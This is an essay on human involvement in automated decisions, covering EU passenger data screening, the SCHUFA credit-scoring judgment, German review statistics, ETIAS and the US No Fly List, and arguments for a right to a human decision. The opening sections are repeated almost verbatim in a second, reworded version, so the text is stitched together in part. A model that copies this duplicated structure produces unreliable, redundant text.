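# Human Involvement in High-Stakes Automated Decisions: When Taking People Out Becomes Unfair

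## What it means for a human to be involved in an automated decision

An automated decision is a conclusion that software reaches about a person by evaluating data about them, and that someone then acts on. Lenders use them to refuse loans, employers to sift applicants, welfare agencies to set benefits, and border authorities to choose which travellers to search. Evaluation separates a decision from a rule that merely runs on a computer. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of each. When a business accepts only certain payment cards, the system that rejects other cards is just applying a decision the business has already made. A lettings platform makes a decision about a person when it weighs their letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease.

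Almost all of these decisions involve people in some way. Someone chose the data and wrote the criteria, and an official often signs the decision letter. So "a human is involved" means very little until we know at what stage that person is involved and what they can do at that point.

### Where a person can stand

People are involved at every stage of the automated screening of airline passengers in the EU, but they do quite different things. Under the EU (2016) directive on passenger name records (the data an airline collects with a booking), an airline sends a passenger's record to a national office called a passenger information unit. Software there compares the record with police databases or with criteria that officials set in advance. If the software finds a match, a staff member looks at the case before passing it to the police or border authorities, who decide what to do, such as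 pulling the passenger aside for a search after her flight lands. She can go to court afterwards.

Some of them designed the rule. The unit's staff set the criteria together with the police and have to review them regularly. Suppose one criterion picks out people who paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure. Whoever wrote it was thinking about smugglers in general and could not know that this passenger booked late because her father was ill. The quality of their work affects her chances a great deal, but nobody at this stage considers her individually, so the ICO does not treat designing a system as meaningful involvement in its decisions. Human designers still matter, because they at least guarantee that somebody chose the rule. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out self-learning systems that can change the passenger criteria, or their weights, without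 human intervention or review, as one of its judges explains in a speech (Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*).

Other people enter data. A travel agent who mistypes a surname can cause an ordinary traveller to be matched with a wanted man, but the agent doesn't judge whether the traveller deserves to be searched. According to the ICO, a decision is still automated if the human only types in the data.

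The border officer has a different role. He receives the match as advice, considers it alongside whatever else he knows, and must decide what happens next. The passenger can tell him in person about her father, information the software did not have, and he can let her go.

Before the case reached the officer, a member of the unit's staff had to approve the match at a desk. Unlike the officer, this reviewer works from the file, without the passenger, and starts from an output that will go forward unless something seems wrong with it. The reviewer can help her more than any other human in the process, because rejecting a mistaken match lets her walk through the airport without ever learning that software flagged her. But the reviewer may also approve a mistaken match without giving her a chance to speak.

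The last person involved is the judge who hears an appeal. A judge has time and authority, and listens to both sides. But by then the officers have searched her and she may have missed a connection. She must also start the proceedings herself, which makes sense only if she has some idea what happened. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) sets out her rights under EU law. Before she goes to court, the authorities must enable her to understand how the criteria and the programs work, though they need not show her the criteria themselves. Once she is in court, both she and the judge should be able to examine the grounds and the evidence, including the criteria, but the authorities may withhold them from her where state security is at stake.

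Timing therefore matters as much as the person's rank. From here on, *meaningful human involvement* means that a person with the authority, information, skill and time to change the outcome considers the individual case before the decision takes effect. Regulators have more detailed criteria. A *solely automated decision* is one where no human plays a meaningful part before it takes effect. It is still solely automated if there is a right of appeal, which only adds *human review*. Human review means that a person checks a system's output in an individual case, either before the decision takes effect or long after.

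*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a further distinction that job titles hide, between a human who acts as a gate and one who acts as a switch. With a gate, the process cannot produce a decision until the person contributes something. With a switch, the process runs by default and the person can step in. For example, one system might search a passenger only if an officer approves, while another gives the officer thirty seconds to object before the search order goes out. The screens might look nearly identical, but if the officer is away, the passenger is searched only under the second system.

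Baum and Laux don't think a gate always protects people better. A mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", but an official who approves everything without weighing it is *rubber-stamping*, which they do not count as oversight. A well-prepared supervisor with a working veto may protect the passenger better than a bored approver.

Much of the literature describes human involvement with the metaphor of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and intervening in exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every case is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping as volume rises, while reviewing aggregates can handle the volume but detects harm to individuals late. These terms are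 more useful to designers than to the person affected, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for decisions about people. They trace it to remote control of machines, where information comes in from sensors and instructions travel back. A system that decides about people has no such return path, and they think the phrase now serves mainly to reassure. They would instead ask who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

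### When a recommendation is already the decision

Unlike a recommendation, a decision settles the outcome. A person's signature formally marks the decision, but an automated score can settle the outcome even when a person signs.

The leading example is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German credit case decided by the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender refused a loan to a consumer, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. The agency disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused, citing trade secrecy, to reveal the factors it had used or their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

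The Court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself the decision. They also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ might be unable to learn the logic behind her score, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it to her and the bank, which would, generally does not have the information.

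As Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the same score can therefore be a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a threshold and only advice at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. Its classification depends on how people use it, which the agency may not know when it calculates the score.

The obvious measure of human involvement is how often reviewers *override* the system, meaning they depart from its output, though I would be careful about relying on this rate alone. If border officers search every passenger the software flags, the match determines who is searched and the officers only carry out the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that decisions may be solely automated in substance when officials routinely approve a system's predictions without evaluating them independently.

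## What it means for a human to be involved in an automated decision

An automated decision is a conclusion about a person that software reaches by evaluating data about them, and that someone then acts on. Lenders use such decisions to refuse loans, employers to sift applicants, welfare agencies to set benefits, and border authorities to choose which travellers to search. Evaluation distinguishes these decisions from the automatic application of a fixed rule. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, illustrates the difference with two examples. A lettings platform makes a decision about a person when it weighs their letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then blocks the lease. When a business accepts only certain payment cards, the system that rejects other cards is just applying a decision the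 business has already made.

Many decisions that are called automated involve people at some stage. People choose the data and write the criteria, and often an official signs the decision letter. So the claim that "a human is involved" means little until we know at what stage that person is involved and what they can do there.

### Where a person can stand

People can be involved in an automated decision at several stages, doing different things at each. For example, border officers might pull a passenger aside for a search after her flight lands. Under the EU (2016) directive on passenger name records (the data an airline collects with a booking), the airline sends her record to a national office called a passenger information unit, where software compares it with police databases or with criteria that officials set in advance. If the software finds a match, a staff member looks at the case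 before passing it to the police or border authorities, who decide what to do about her. She can go to court afterwards.

Some of them designed the rule. The unit's staff set the criteria with the police and must review them regularly. Suppose one criterion picks out people who paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure. Whoever wrote it was thinking about smugglers in general and could not know that this passenger booked late because her father was ill. The quality of their work greatly affects her chances, but nobody at this stage considers her individually, so the ICO does not treat designing a system as meaningful involvement in its decisions.

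Human involvement can matter even in an automated decision, because a human designer at least ensures that a person chose the rule. In the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, Biltgen (2024), a judge of the Court of Justice of the European Union, recounts how the Court in 2022 ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria for assessing passengers, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review.

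Other people enter data. If a travel agent mistypes a traveller's surname, the system can wrongly match her to a wanted man. But the agent doesn't judge whether the traveller should be searched, and according to the ICO, a decision is still automated if the human only enters the data.

The border officer, by contrast, receives the match as advice, alongside whatever else he knows, and has to decide what happens next. The passenger standing in front of him can tell him about her father, information that was not in the software's data, and he can let her go.

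Before the case reached the officer, a member of the unit's staff had to approve the match. That job resembles the officer's, but the reviewer typically starts from an output that will go forward unless something seems wrong with it, and works from the file, without the passenger present. If the reviewer catches a mistake, the passenger walks through the airport and never learns that software flagged her, but if the reviewer misses it, the match is approved before she has had a chance to speak.

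The judge who hears an appeal is the last person involved. A judge has time and authority and listens to both sides, but by then officers have searched the passenger and she may have missed a connection. She also has to start the proceedings herself, which she can only sensibly do if she has some idea what happened. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), EU law requires the authorities to enable her to understand how the criteria and the programs work, though they need not show her the criteria themselves. Once the case is in court, both she and the judge should be able to examine the grounds and the evidence, including the criteria, but the authorities may withhold them from her where there is a threat to state security.

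*Meaningful human involvement* means that a person with the authority, information, skill and time to change the outcome considers the individual case before the decision takes effect. Regulators have more detailed criteria. A *solely automated decision* is one in which no human plays a meaningful part before it takes effect. *Human review* means that a person checks a system's output in an individual case, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal. A right of appeal adds human review, but it doesn't stop a decision from being solely automated.

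A job title also doesn't show whether a person acts as a gate or a switch, a distinction drawn in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). When the person is a gate, the process cannot produce a decision until they contribute something. When the person is a switch, the process runs by default and they can step in. For example, one system might order a search of a passenger only if an officer approves, while another gives the officer thirty seconds to object before the order goes out. The screens might look nearly identical, but if the officer is away, only the second system orders the search.

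Baum and Laux don't think a gate always protects people better. A mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", but an official who clicks "approve" on everything without weighing it is *rubber-stamping*, which in their view provides no meaningful oversight. A well-prepared supervisor with a working veto may protect the passenger better than a bored approver.

Much of the literature describes human involvement with the metaphor of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and intervening in exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every case is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. The paper adds that reviewing aggregate results works at high volume but reveals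 harm to individuals late.

The "loop" vocabulary is useful to designers, but Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop it for most decisions about people. They trace the term to remotely supervised machines, where sensors send information to an operator and the operator sends instructions back. Decision systems have no such return path, and Wilson and colleagues think the phrase is now often used to reassure people. They would instead ask who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

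### When a recommendation is already the decision

A decision settles an outcome that a recommendation leaves open. A signature formally marks the decision, but in practice a score can settle the outcome even though a person signs.

The leading example is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German credit case decided by the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

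The Court disagreed because, according to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself the decision. They also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information.

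Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same credit score can be a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a threshold and only advice at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. Its classification therefore depends on how people use it, which the agency may not know when it calculates the score.

The override rate, meaning how often reviewers depart from a system's output, is some evidence of human involvement, but weak evidence on its own. If border officers search every passenger the software flags, the match looks very much like the decision, with the officers carrying it out. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that when decision-makers routinely approve predictions without evaluating them independently, their decisions may in substance be solely automated. But a reviewer who agrees every time may have weighed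 every case and had a very good system. Her involvement depends on whether she would have departed from the output had the case called for it, which a count of agreements can't show. Sincerity isn't enough either, because a system can shift an operator's attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgement, while the operator remains formally responsible for it, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out.

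Sometimes a person makes a real decision, but too late in the process. Suppose hiring software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a manager carefully reads the remaining 100 files. Only those 100 applicants get a human decision, even though a person makes the final choice. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe this as a general problem with multi-stage processes. Early automation can rule out outcomes regardless of what people do later, and focusing on the last step distracts from this. Keystone Law (2026), a law firm, reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, apparently without realising it.

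### Three ways of not knowing why

A decision is *opaque* when the affected person cannot find out or understand the reasons for it. This can happen in three ways, which require different remedies.

The reasons for a decision may be secret. SCHUFA knew which factors went into OQ's score and chose not to share them. Passenger information units keep their criteria from travellers, who could otherwise book trips that avoid them. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, if the interests in secrecy allow it.

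The reasons may be available but too technical for the reader, in which case they need to be explained in plain language. Several pages of formulas would not help a borrower who has been refused a loan. Biltgen describes an Austrian case about a credit assessment in which Advocate General Richard de la Tour, an adviser to the Court, took the view that the company need not hand over the algorithm but must explain accessibly what method and criteria it used and how it weighted them.

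The reasons may also be too complex for anyone to follow, including the system's builders. The Court raised this concern about self-learning software in passenger screening, where it "might be impossible to understand" why a program arrived at a match. Disclosure and plain language don't help much in such cases. An authority can use a simpler system or look for another way to show that the result was sound.

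Human decisions can have the same problem. Biltgen also recounts a case from before the current wave of AI, in which Spanish authorities refused entry or a visa to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because German authorities had entered an alert against them in a shared European database. The alert gave no reason, so the human officials who refused them could explain no more than a computer could. The Court held in 2006 that Spain had broken EU law by not checking whether the men posed a genuine threat. An officer who stops a traveller on a hunch may also be unable to say what prompted the hunch.

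### Fair procedure, good reasons and wrong matches

*Procedural fairness* is fairness in how someone makes a decision, such as whether an officer hears a passenger out before searching her bag. *Distributive fairness* is fairness in who ends up with what, such as whether searches fall mainly on one ethnic group. A decision process can have one without the other. A lottery for searches spreads the burden evenly but gives passengers no chance to explain themselves, while a patient officer might hear everyone's story and still search mostly members of one group.

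An *explanation* is an account of which facts and rules led to a decision, such as "The software flagged you because you paid cash for a one-way ticket." A *justification* shows that the decision was right, so it would also have to show that paying cash for a one-way ticket is a good enough reason to search someone. A clear explanation can show a passenger that the decision was indefensible. One reason to want explanations is that people can use them to challenge a decision and get it changed. The practical ability to do this is called *contestability*.

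A *false positive* is a person the system flags who lacks the feature it looks for, such as an innocent traveller marked as a possible smuggler. The share of flagged people who are false positives depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common the feature is among everyone the system checks. Suppose 100,000 passengers pass through an airport and ten of them are smuggling. If the software flags nine of the smugglers and 1% of the other passengers, it produces nine correct matches and about a thousand wrong ones. Although it classifies 99% of passengers correctly, over 99% of the people it flags are innocent. Actual screening in the EU has produced a lower share of false positives, but Biltgen reports that five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019 still proved to be incorrect matches.

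### The question

Suppose an authority abolishes the desk review of matches, but the software makes no more mistakes than the reviewers did, the passenger gets an explanation she can understand of why it flagged her, and she can still appeal effectively. Has the authority wronged her by removing the human reviewer? If so, removing the human is unfair in itself. If not, it is unfair only when it leads to more mistakes or deprives her of an explanation or an effective appeal, and the remaining question is how often that happens.

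Writers on the subject take roughly four positions. Some hold that institutions owe people a human decision, so a machine's decision would wrong the passenger even if it were accurate and well explained. Others think institutions owe her reasons and a way to contest the decision, whoever makes it. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, comes close to this view in calling for transparency, due process and explainable government systems. A third group would hold humans and algorithms to the same standard, and considers an opaque algorithm no worse than an equally opaque officer with the same record. A fourth regards the human check as the wrong safeguard altogether. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, who holds this view, as arguing that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

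## How airline passengers are screened for risk, and what human review does there

Whether an authority would wrong a passenger by abolishing the desk review of matches depends partly on what the reviewers do. In the EU's passenger name record (PNR) system, they do two different jobs because the software flags people in two ways. It flags passengers who resemble someone, or carry something, already on a police list, and it flags passengers whose trips fit a pattern that officials associate with crime.

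### From the booking to the border

Screening starts with what passengers tell airlines. A booking record can hold the travel dates and route, contact details, form of payment, travel agent, seat and baggage. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) explains that airlines collect this information for their own business and that nobody verifies it. Airlines don't have to ask passengers for anything more, but they must send what they have to the national passenger information unit 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed.

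The unit's software then compares the record with lists. Most units use national police databases, the Schengen Information System, in which European authorities share alerts about people and objects, and Interpol's register of stolen and lost travel documents. An official has already chosen to list each person or object, so matching is meant to find people the authorities are already looking for and doesn't create new suspicions. Its errors are mainly cases of mistaken identity. According to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), many false hits come from similar spellings of names, and booking data often lack a date of birth that would tell two people apart.

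Pattern matching is meant to find people the police don't know yet. Officials draw on past investigations and intelligence to write "pre-determined criteria", which practitioners also call targeting rules. The European Commission gives the example of passengers who bought last-minute tickets in cash for a route that drug traffickers often use. If analysis of old bookings shows that couriers have moved to another route, officials can write a new rule or refine an existing one. Some countries test each rule on historical data and drop it if it produces matches unrelated to terrorism or serious crime.

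A pattern match can be wrong even when every fact in it is right. For example, a passenger might buy a one-way ticket the day before her flight because her father is ill, and pay cash. If the software flags her as a possible smuggler, the mistake is in the inference from those facts to smuggling, so checking her date of birth wouldn't correct it.

For a list match, the reviewer has to establish whether this passenger is the person in the alert, and a birth date or passport number will often settle that. She has to judge a pattern match by whether the booking gives any real reason to suspect this passenger, but the fact that would clear the passenger (the sick father) isn't in the booking.

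If the reviewer confirms the match, the unit passes the case on. In Germany, the unit is part of the Federal Criminal Police Office and forwards cases to the Federal Police or customs, whose officers look for the passenger at the airport. Depending on the alert, they may arrest him, find out where he lives, check him openly, secretly record his movements, or refuse him entry.

Reviewers often don't learn how a case ended. The European Commission reported in 2020 that police and other authorities in some countries gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. The units' staff wanted that feedback to improve the matching. It would presumably help their own judgement too, since reviewers who never hear that they sent officers after the wrong person have little chance to learn from the mistake.

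### What German reviewers did in 2025

Germany's federal government gave detailed figures for 2025 in an answer to members of parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, 2026). The table shows them alongside the 2024 figures from heise online's *BKA*. A "case" is all the matches the software produces for one passenger on one flight.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
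|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers counted repeatedly) | about 153.7 million | 176,893,553 |
| Cases from list matching | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matching | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases forwarded after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |

In 2025 the two kinds of matching together produced 247,042 cases, about one for every 700 passengers. Staff reviewed all of them, forwarded 100,406 and discarded the other 146,636, or about 59%. The year before, they discarded 58%. Staff don't seem to be simply approving whatever the system flags. Without their review, the discarded cases would also have gone to the police or customs.

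The reviewers also seem to have had some time to think. The police unit had 100 posts in June 2026, all filled, or roughly 2,470 cases per post per year. Assuming 220 working days, that is about eleven cases a day, or some forty minutes for each. The true figure must be lower, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search its stored data in 2025, and some of the 100 people presumably manage the others. Reviewers also have less time per case on busy days, but even twenty minutes is enough to compare two dates of birth.

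It is much harder to tell whether the reviewers were right, because the government reports no independent check of their decisions to discard cases rather than forward them. Some of the 146,636 discarded cases may have been genuine matches. The figures also don't show how many wanted people the software failed to flag.

In 12,819 instances, officers met the passenger from a forwarded hit and confirmed that he was the person named in the alert. The largest group, 5,408, were people whom the police wanted to check openly, and 1,556 were people wanted for arrest. Most of the 100,406 forwarded hits had nothing to do with wanted people, so the gap between the two totals does not show that reviewers wrongly confirmed nearly nine cases out of ten.

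According to the Deutscher Bundestag document, 76,204 of the forwarded hits were based on alerts for objects, but the government doesn't list the objects and has no statistics on the outcomes of these hits. Many probably involved lost or stolen travel documents, since a passport number is one of the few things in a passenger's record that could match an alert for an object. Subtracting these hits leaves roughly 24,000 forwarded cases, though the government may not have counted hits and cases in the same way. Officers confirmed the person's identity in about half that number. The rest would include people who booked but never flew, people the officers failed to find, pattern matches, and people the reviewer mistook for someone else. Nobody outside the authorities can say how many belong in each group.

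The figures are even less informative about pattern matching. The 4,615 pattern cases made up less than 2% of the total, and the government doesn't report how many of them reviewers forwarded. Reviewers could have discarded nearly all of them or hardly any, and the overall rate would still have been close to 59%. That rate therefore describes how the desk handles mistaken identity, and is almost no guide to how it would treat the passenger with the one-way ticket.

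A high discard rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, either, because it also depends on how loosely the software matches. If a program flags everyone whose surname resembles a wanted person's, reviewers can reject most of the results without much skill. *Passenger data at German police* reports that only 1,960 of 111,588 hits survived review in 2019, though the authorities may have counted differently then.

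### Why the Court of Justice requires a human reviewer

EU law requires German reviewers to look at every match. The fullest account of the reasons comes from *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian human rights association's challenge to Belgium's passenger data law. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the PNR directive, but only after interpreting it much more strictly than its wording suggested.

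The argument for human review starts from the fact that automated analysis is bound to make some mistakes, because it uses unverified data and criteria that officials fixed in advance. As evidence, the Court cited the Commission's figure that at least five in six matches in 2018 and 2019 proved incorrect "following individual review by non-automated means".

The figure is calculated as if the reviewers were always right, so it measures how often they disagreed with the software. It would be the same whether they had reviewed the matches excellently or rejected five in six at random. It is good evidence that the software's output is unfit to act on directly, but it doesn't show how well the reviewers checked that output. It also combines list matching and pattern matching.

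The Court accepted that so many false positives limited the system's value against terrorism and serious crime, but held that they did not make it unsuitable, because the system had identified some passengers who did present a risk. Its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows, so the passenger information unit may pass on a match only after a person has reviewed it individually. The police and border authorities may not take a decision that significantly affects a passenger based on the automated processing alone. General data protection law has similar rules. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

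This reasoning justifies human review mainly by the software's mistakes, so the case for it would weaken if the software made fewer. List matching may improve in this way, because the EU is building a central router through which airlines will send data from the boarding process. German members of parliament describe checking the booking data as one of the router's purposes. The router was not yet operating in June 2026, but once it is, it should eliminate many mistaken identities before they reach a reviewer. Pattern matching would improve much less, because its typical mistake is to suspect someone whose details are correct.

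Better data would not remove the need for reviewers to check for discrimination. The Court requires them to look for discriminatory results as well as false positives, even where the people who wrote the criteria have tried to avoid discrimination.

The Court excluded self-learning systems partly out of the same concern for review. It reasoned that criteria a program can rewrite by itself are not "pre-determined", and that the opacity of such systems could make the individual review redundant. A reviewer who cannot find out why the program flagged a passenger could form her own impression of the booking, but she couldn't tell whether the flag was a mistake or was based on something she had missed. The passenger could also hardly prove in court that a result was discriminatory if nobody could reconstruct how the program reached it.

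Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the ban on machine learning as covering only systems that change their criteria without any human involvement, or that are too opaque for an effective court challenge. He had earlier worked on a similar case against the directive for a German campaign group, so he has no obvious motive for understating the ban. On his reading, an agency could presumably use software to find patterns in old cases if an official then examined and approved each criterion. He adds that future programs may be able to give satisfactory reasons for their recommendations, and the opacity objection would then no longer apply to them.

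For human review to be adequate, member states must give the reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for reviewing matches. The Court held that these should enable a reviewer to verify whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the processing was free of discrimination. The reviewer must hold back a match if nothing in it supports a reasonable suspicion or if she has reason to believe the result is discriminatory. The unit must document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful, and it must have enough staff and equipment to carry them out. The passenger's right to understand how the software's criteria work extends to the reviewers' criteria.

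### Whether the check can bear the weight

The Court left it to the member states to write these review criteria, and critics doubt that they can. Thönnes found none in the judgment and finds it hard to imagine any that could make up for such an extreme rate of false positives. In their chapter of *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (2023), edited by Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, he and Niovi Vavoula point out that the judges never said how many false positives would be too many. They argue that the low base rate makes a very high rate almost mathematically certain.

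That argument is stronger against screening by pattern than against screening by list. Wanted people are rare among passengers too, but a reviewer with a name, birth date and document number can identify a person almost beyond doubt. The reviewer has no comparable information to distinguish a courier who paid cash from a daughter who did.

*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the Court for overlooking reviewers' *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. People may over-rely on software because checking it takes effort, because they lack the skill to challenge it, or because they believe it is better than they are. Many false matches and a lack of agreed procedures make errors even more likely. If this is right, the Court has made the whole system depend on a step that could fail predictably.

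Thönnes and Vavoula, writing in the volume by Brouwer and colleagues, take a more favorable view. They call the Court's insistence on substantive human review extremely important because it guards against automation bias. They worry more about *selective adherence*, which they think is harder to detect than general deference. It occurs when reviewers accept the software's output more readily if it agrees with their own prejudices.

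Reviewers in Germany discarded 59% of the software's cases, so they were not deferring to it across the board. But automation bias could still affect their review of matches that look plausible, where an innocent passenger most needs a careful reviewer. The overall discard rate also wouldn't reveal selective adherence. Reviewers could discard 59% of cases while giving travellers with German names the benefit of the doubt and forwarding equally weak matches for travellers with Arabic names. To find out, someone would have to compare discard rates for different groups, and the government's answer doesn't break them down that way.

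Some legal scholars reject the common claim that analysing passenger data in itself creates a risk of discrimination against particular groups. They seem to be right about the method. The same software can apply a rule about cash payments or a rule about a passenger's religion. Comparing a booking with a criterion or a police list singles out a group only if the criterion does, or if the police filled the list that way.

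EU law forbids screening criteria that refer to race, religion, political opinion, health and similar characteristics. The Court extended the ban to criteria that sound neutral but put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A rule about a smuggling route could do that if most people who fly it share an ethnic background. The Court also limited the free-text field for "general remarks" to details about children travelling alone, so the field can no longer include dietary requests, which might suggest a passenger's religion. But as *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* notes, names, addresses and travel dates can also suggest religion, and the units can't do without them.

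A reviewer probably could not notice such a problem, because she sees one booking at a time. A rule that selects one group far too often may produce matches that each look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone counts them. An analyst with access to all the results is better placed to do that than the reviewer. Human control of the criteria also carries a risk. Janneke Gerards warns in the volume by Brouwer and colleagues that if people take over the work of the predictive algorithm, they may assess risk from their own experience and stereotypes.

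### Automatic approval and human refusal

The EU has designed a second screening system with a different division of labour, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). It screens visa-exempt travellers before they set off. An applicant fills in an online form, and software compares the answers with databases and with "screening rules" based on indicators of security, migration and health risks. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets those indicators.

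If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation with no human involvement. If something matches, staff in the central unit verify the match, then send it to officers in a national unit, who assess the risk and decide. Only an officer can refuse a traveller, so the process concentrates human attention on the people who stand to lose something. Few applicants would object to being approved without human review.

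How well people will decide refusals under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) remains uncertain. Thönnes and Vavoula, writing in Brouwer and colleagues, doubt that national officers will know enough about how rules written by another body work, and they find the legal instructions for assessing a case far from clear. The EU scheduled ETIAS to launch in the last quarter of 2026. For a transitional period of at least six months, travellers can still enter without an authorisation.

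### When officials decide and keep the reasons

The United States has also used both rules and lists. Under the Quiet Skies programme, analysts at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wrote rules based on intelligence about travel patterns, and software picked out the passengers who matched them. These passengers were not on the terrorist watchlist, but they could face extra screening at the airport, and air marshals could watch them during the flight. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the programme in June 2025. She said it had cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack.

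Officials play a much larger part in the No Fly List, which names people who may not board a flight at all. A government agency nominates a person, and staff at a screening centre run by the FBI decide whether the information about that person meets the standard for listing. The TSA then uses software to compare passengers with the list. Airlines must supply each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex for this check, so American screeners have a detail that European reviewers often lack.

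Someone on the No Fly List has therefore had more individual human attention than almost any passenger whom European software flags, but he may never learn why he is on it. A US citizen or permanent resident who has been unable to board can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme to find out whether he is on the list, and if he is, he can ask for the reasons. The government may give him an unclassified summary, part of one, or no reasons at all, depending on what it thinks national security allows. The head of the TSA makes the final decision. The traveller can then go to a federal appeals court, as US citizen Saad Bin Khalid did in *Khalid v. TSA*, but the judges may read classified evidence that the traveller and his lawyers cannot see.

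People who are merely stopped again and again can find it even harder to learn why. In *Mislabeled as a Threat* (2023), the majority staff of the US Senate's homeland security committee counted at least 22 reasons why a traveller might face additional screening, only one of which was being on the watchlist. A traveller who seeks redress may not know which reason applies to her, and so can't tell what she would need to disprove.

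On paper, a European passenger whose booking matched a rule may be better able to defend herself than an American whom officials considered individually. She can learn how the rule works and, unless state security is at stake, see the evidence in court. The American may have to contest the decision without knowing the basis for it, even though a human decided his case from the start.

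## The view that people are owed a human decision

Human decisions can be opaque too, as the No Fly List shows. So if institutions owe people a human decision, the reason can't be that humans are always more open than software. It can't be accuracy either, for anyone who thinks institutions have this duty even when the software is just as accurate. Defenders of the view have to identify something else that a person contributes.

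Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, illustrates the intuition with two cases. A patient waiting for a cancer diagnosis mostly wants it to be right, and may not care whether a doctor or a program made it. But a defendant seems to lose something if sentenced by a robot judge, even if robot judges are less biased than human ones. People can share this intuition without wanting a human to make every decision. The Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) at Oxford proposes a qualified right to a human decision, which would bar AI systems from some decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. Huq's (2020) *A Right to a Human Decision* makes the most thorough case against any such right.

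Suppose officers search everyone the software flags, including the passenger who paid cash for a last-minute ticket to see her sick father. If the software is wrong exactly as often as the officers would be if they chose for themselves, does she still have a complaint?

### The fact nobody recorded

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, examines the ideal of *individual justice*, which requires decision-makers to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

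1. A just decision responds to whatever makes this person's case relevantly different.
2. Software that learned its rule from past cases treats two people alike whenever their recorded features match.
3. Some people differ from the rest in a way that matters and that nobody recorded.
4. A just decision about those people therefore needs someone who can look beyond the recorded features.

Nobody knows in advance who those people are, so the argument supports a human decision for everyone. It applies equally to criteria that officials write themselves, as the EU's passenger units do.

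The passenger's booking doesn't record her father's illness, which an officer could learn about by asking. Adding a field for family emergencies would help her, but not a passenger whose employer sent him abroad at a day's notice.

Computer scientists call a model *individually fair* if it gives similar outcomes to people who are similar for the purpose at hand. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) points out that such a model can still be unjust to an individual, because it generalises between people who share the same features.

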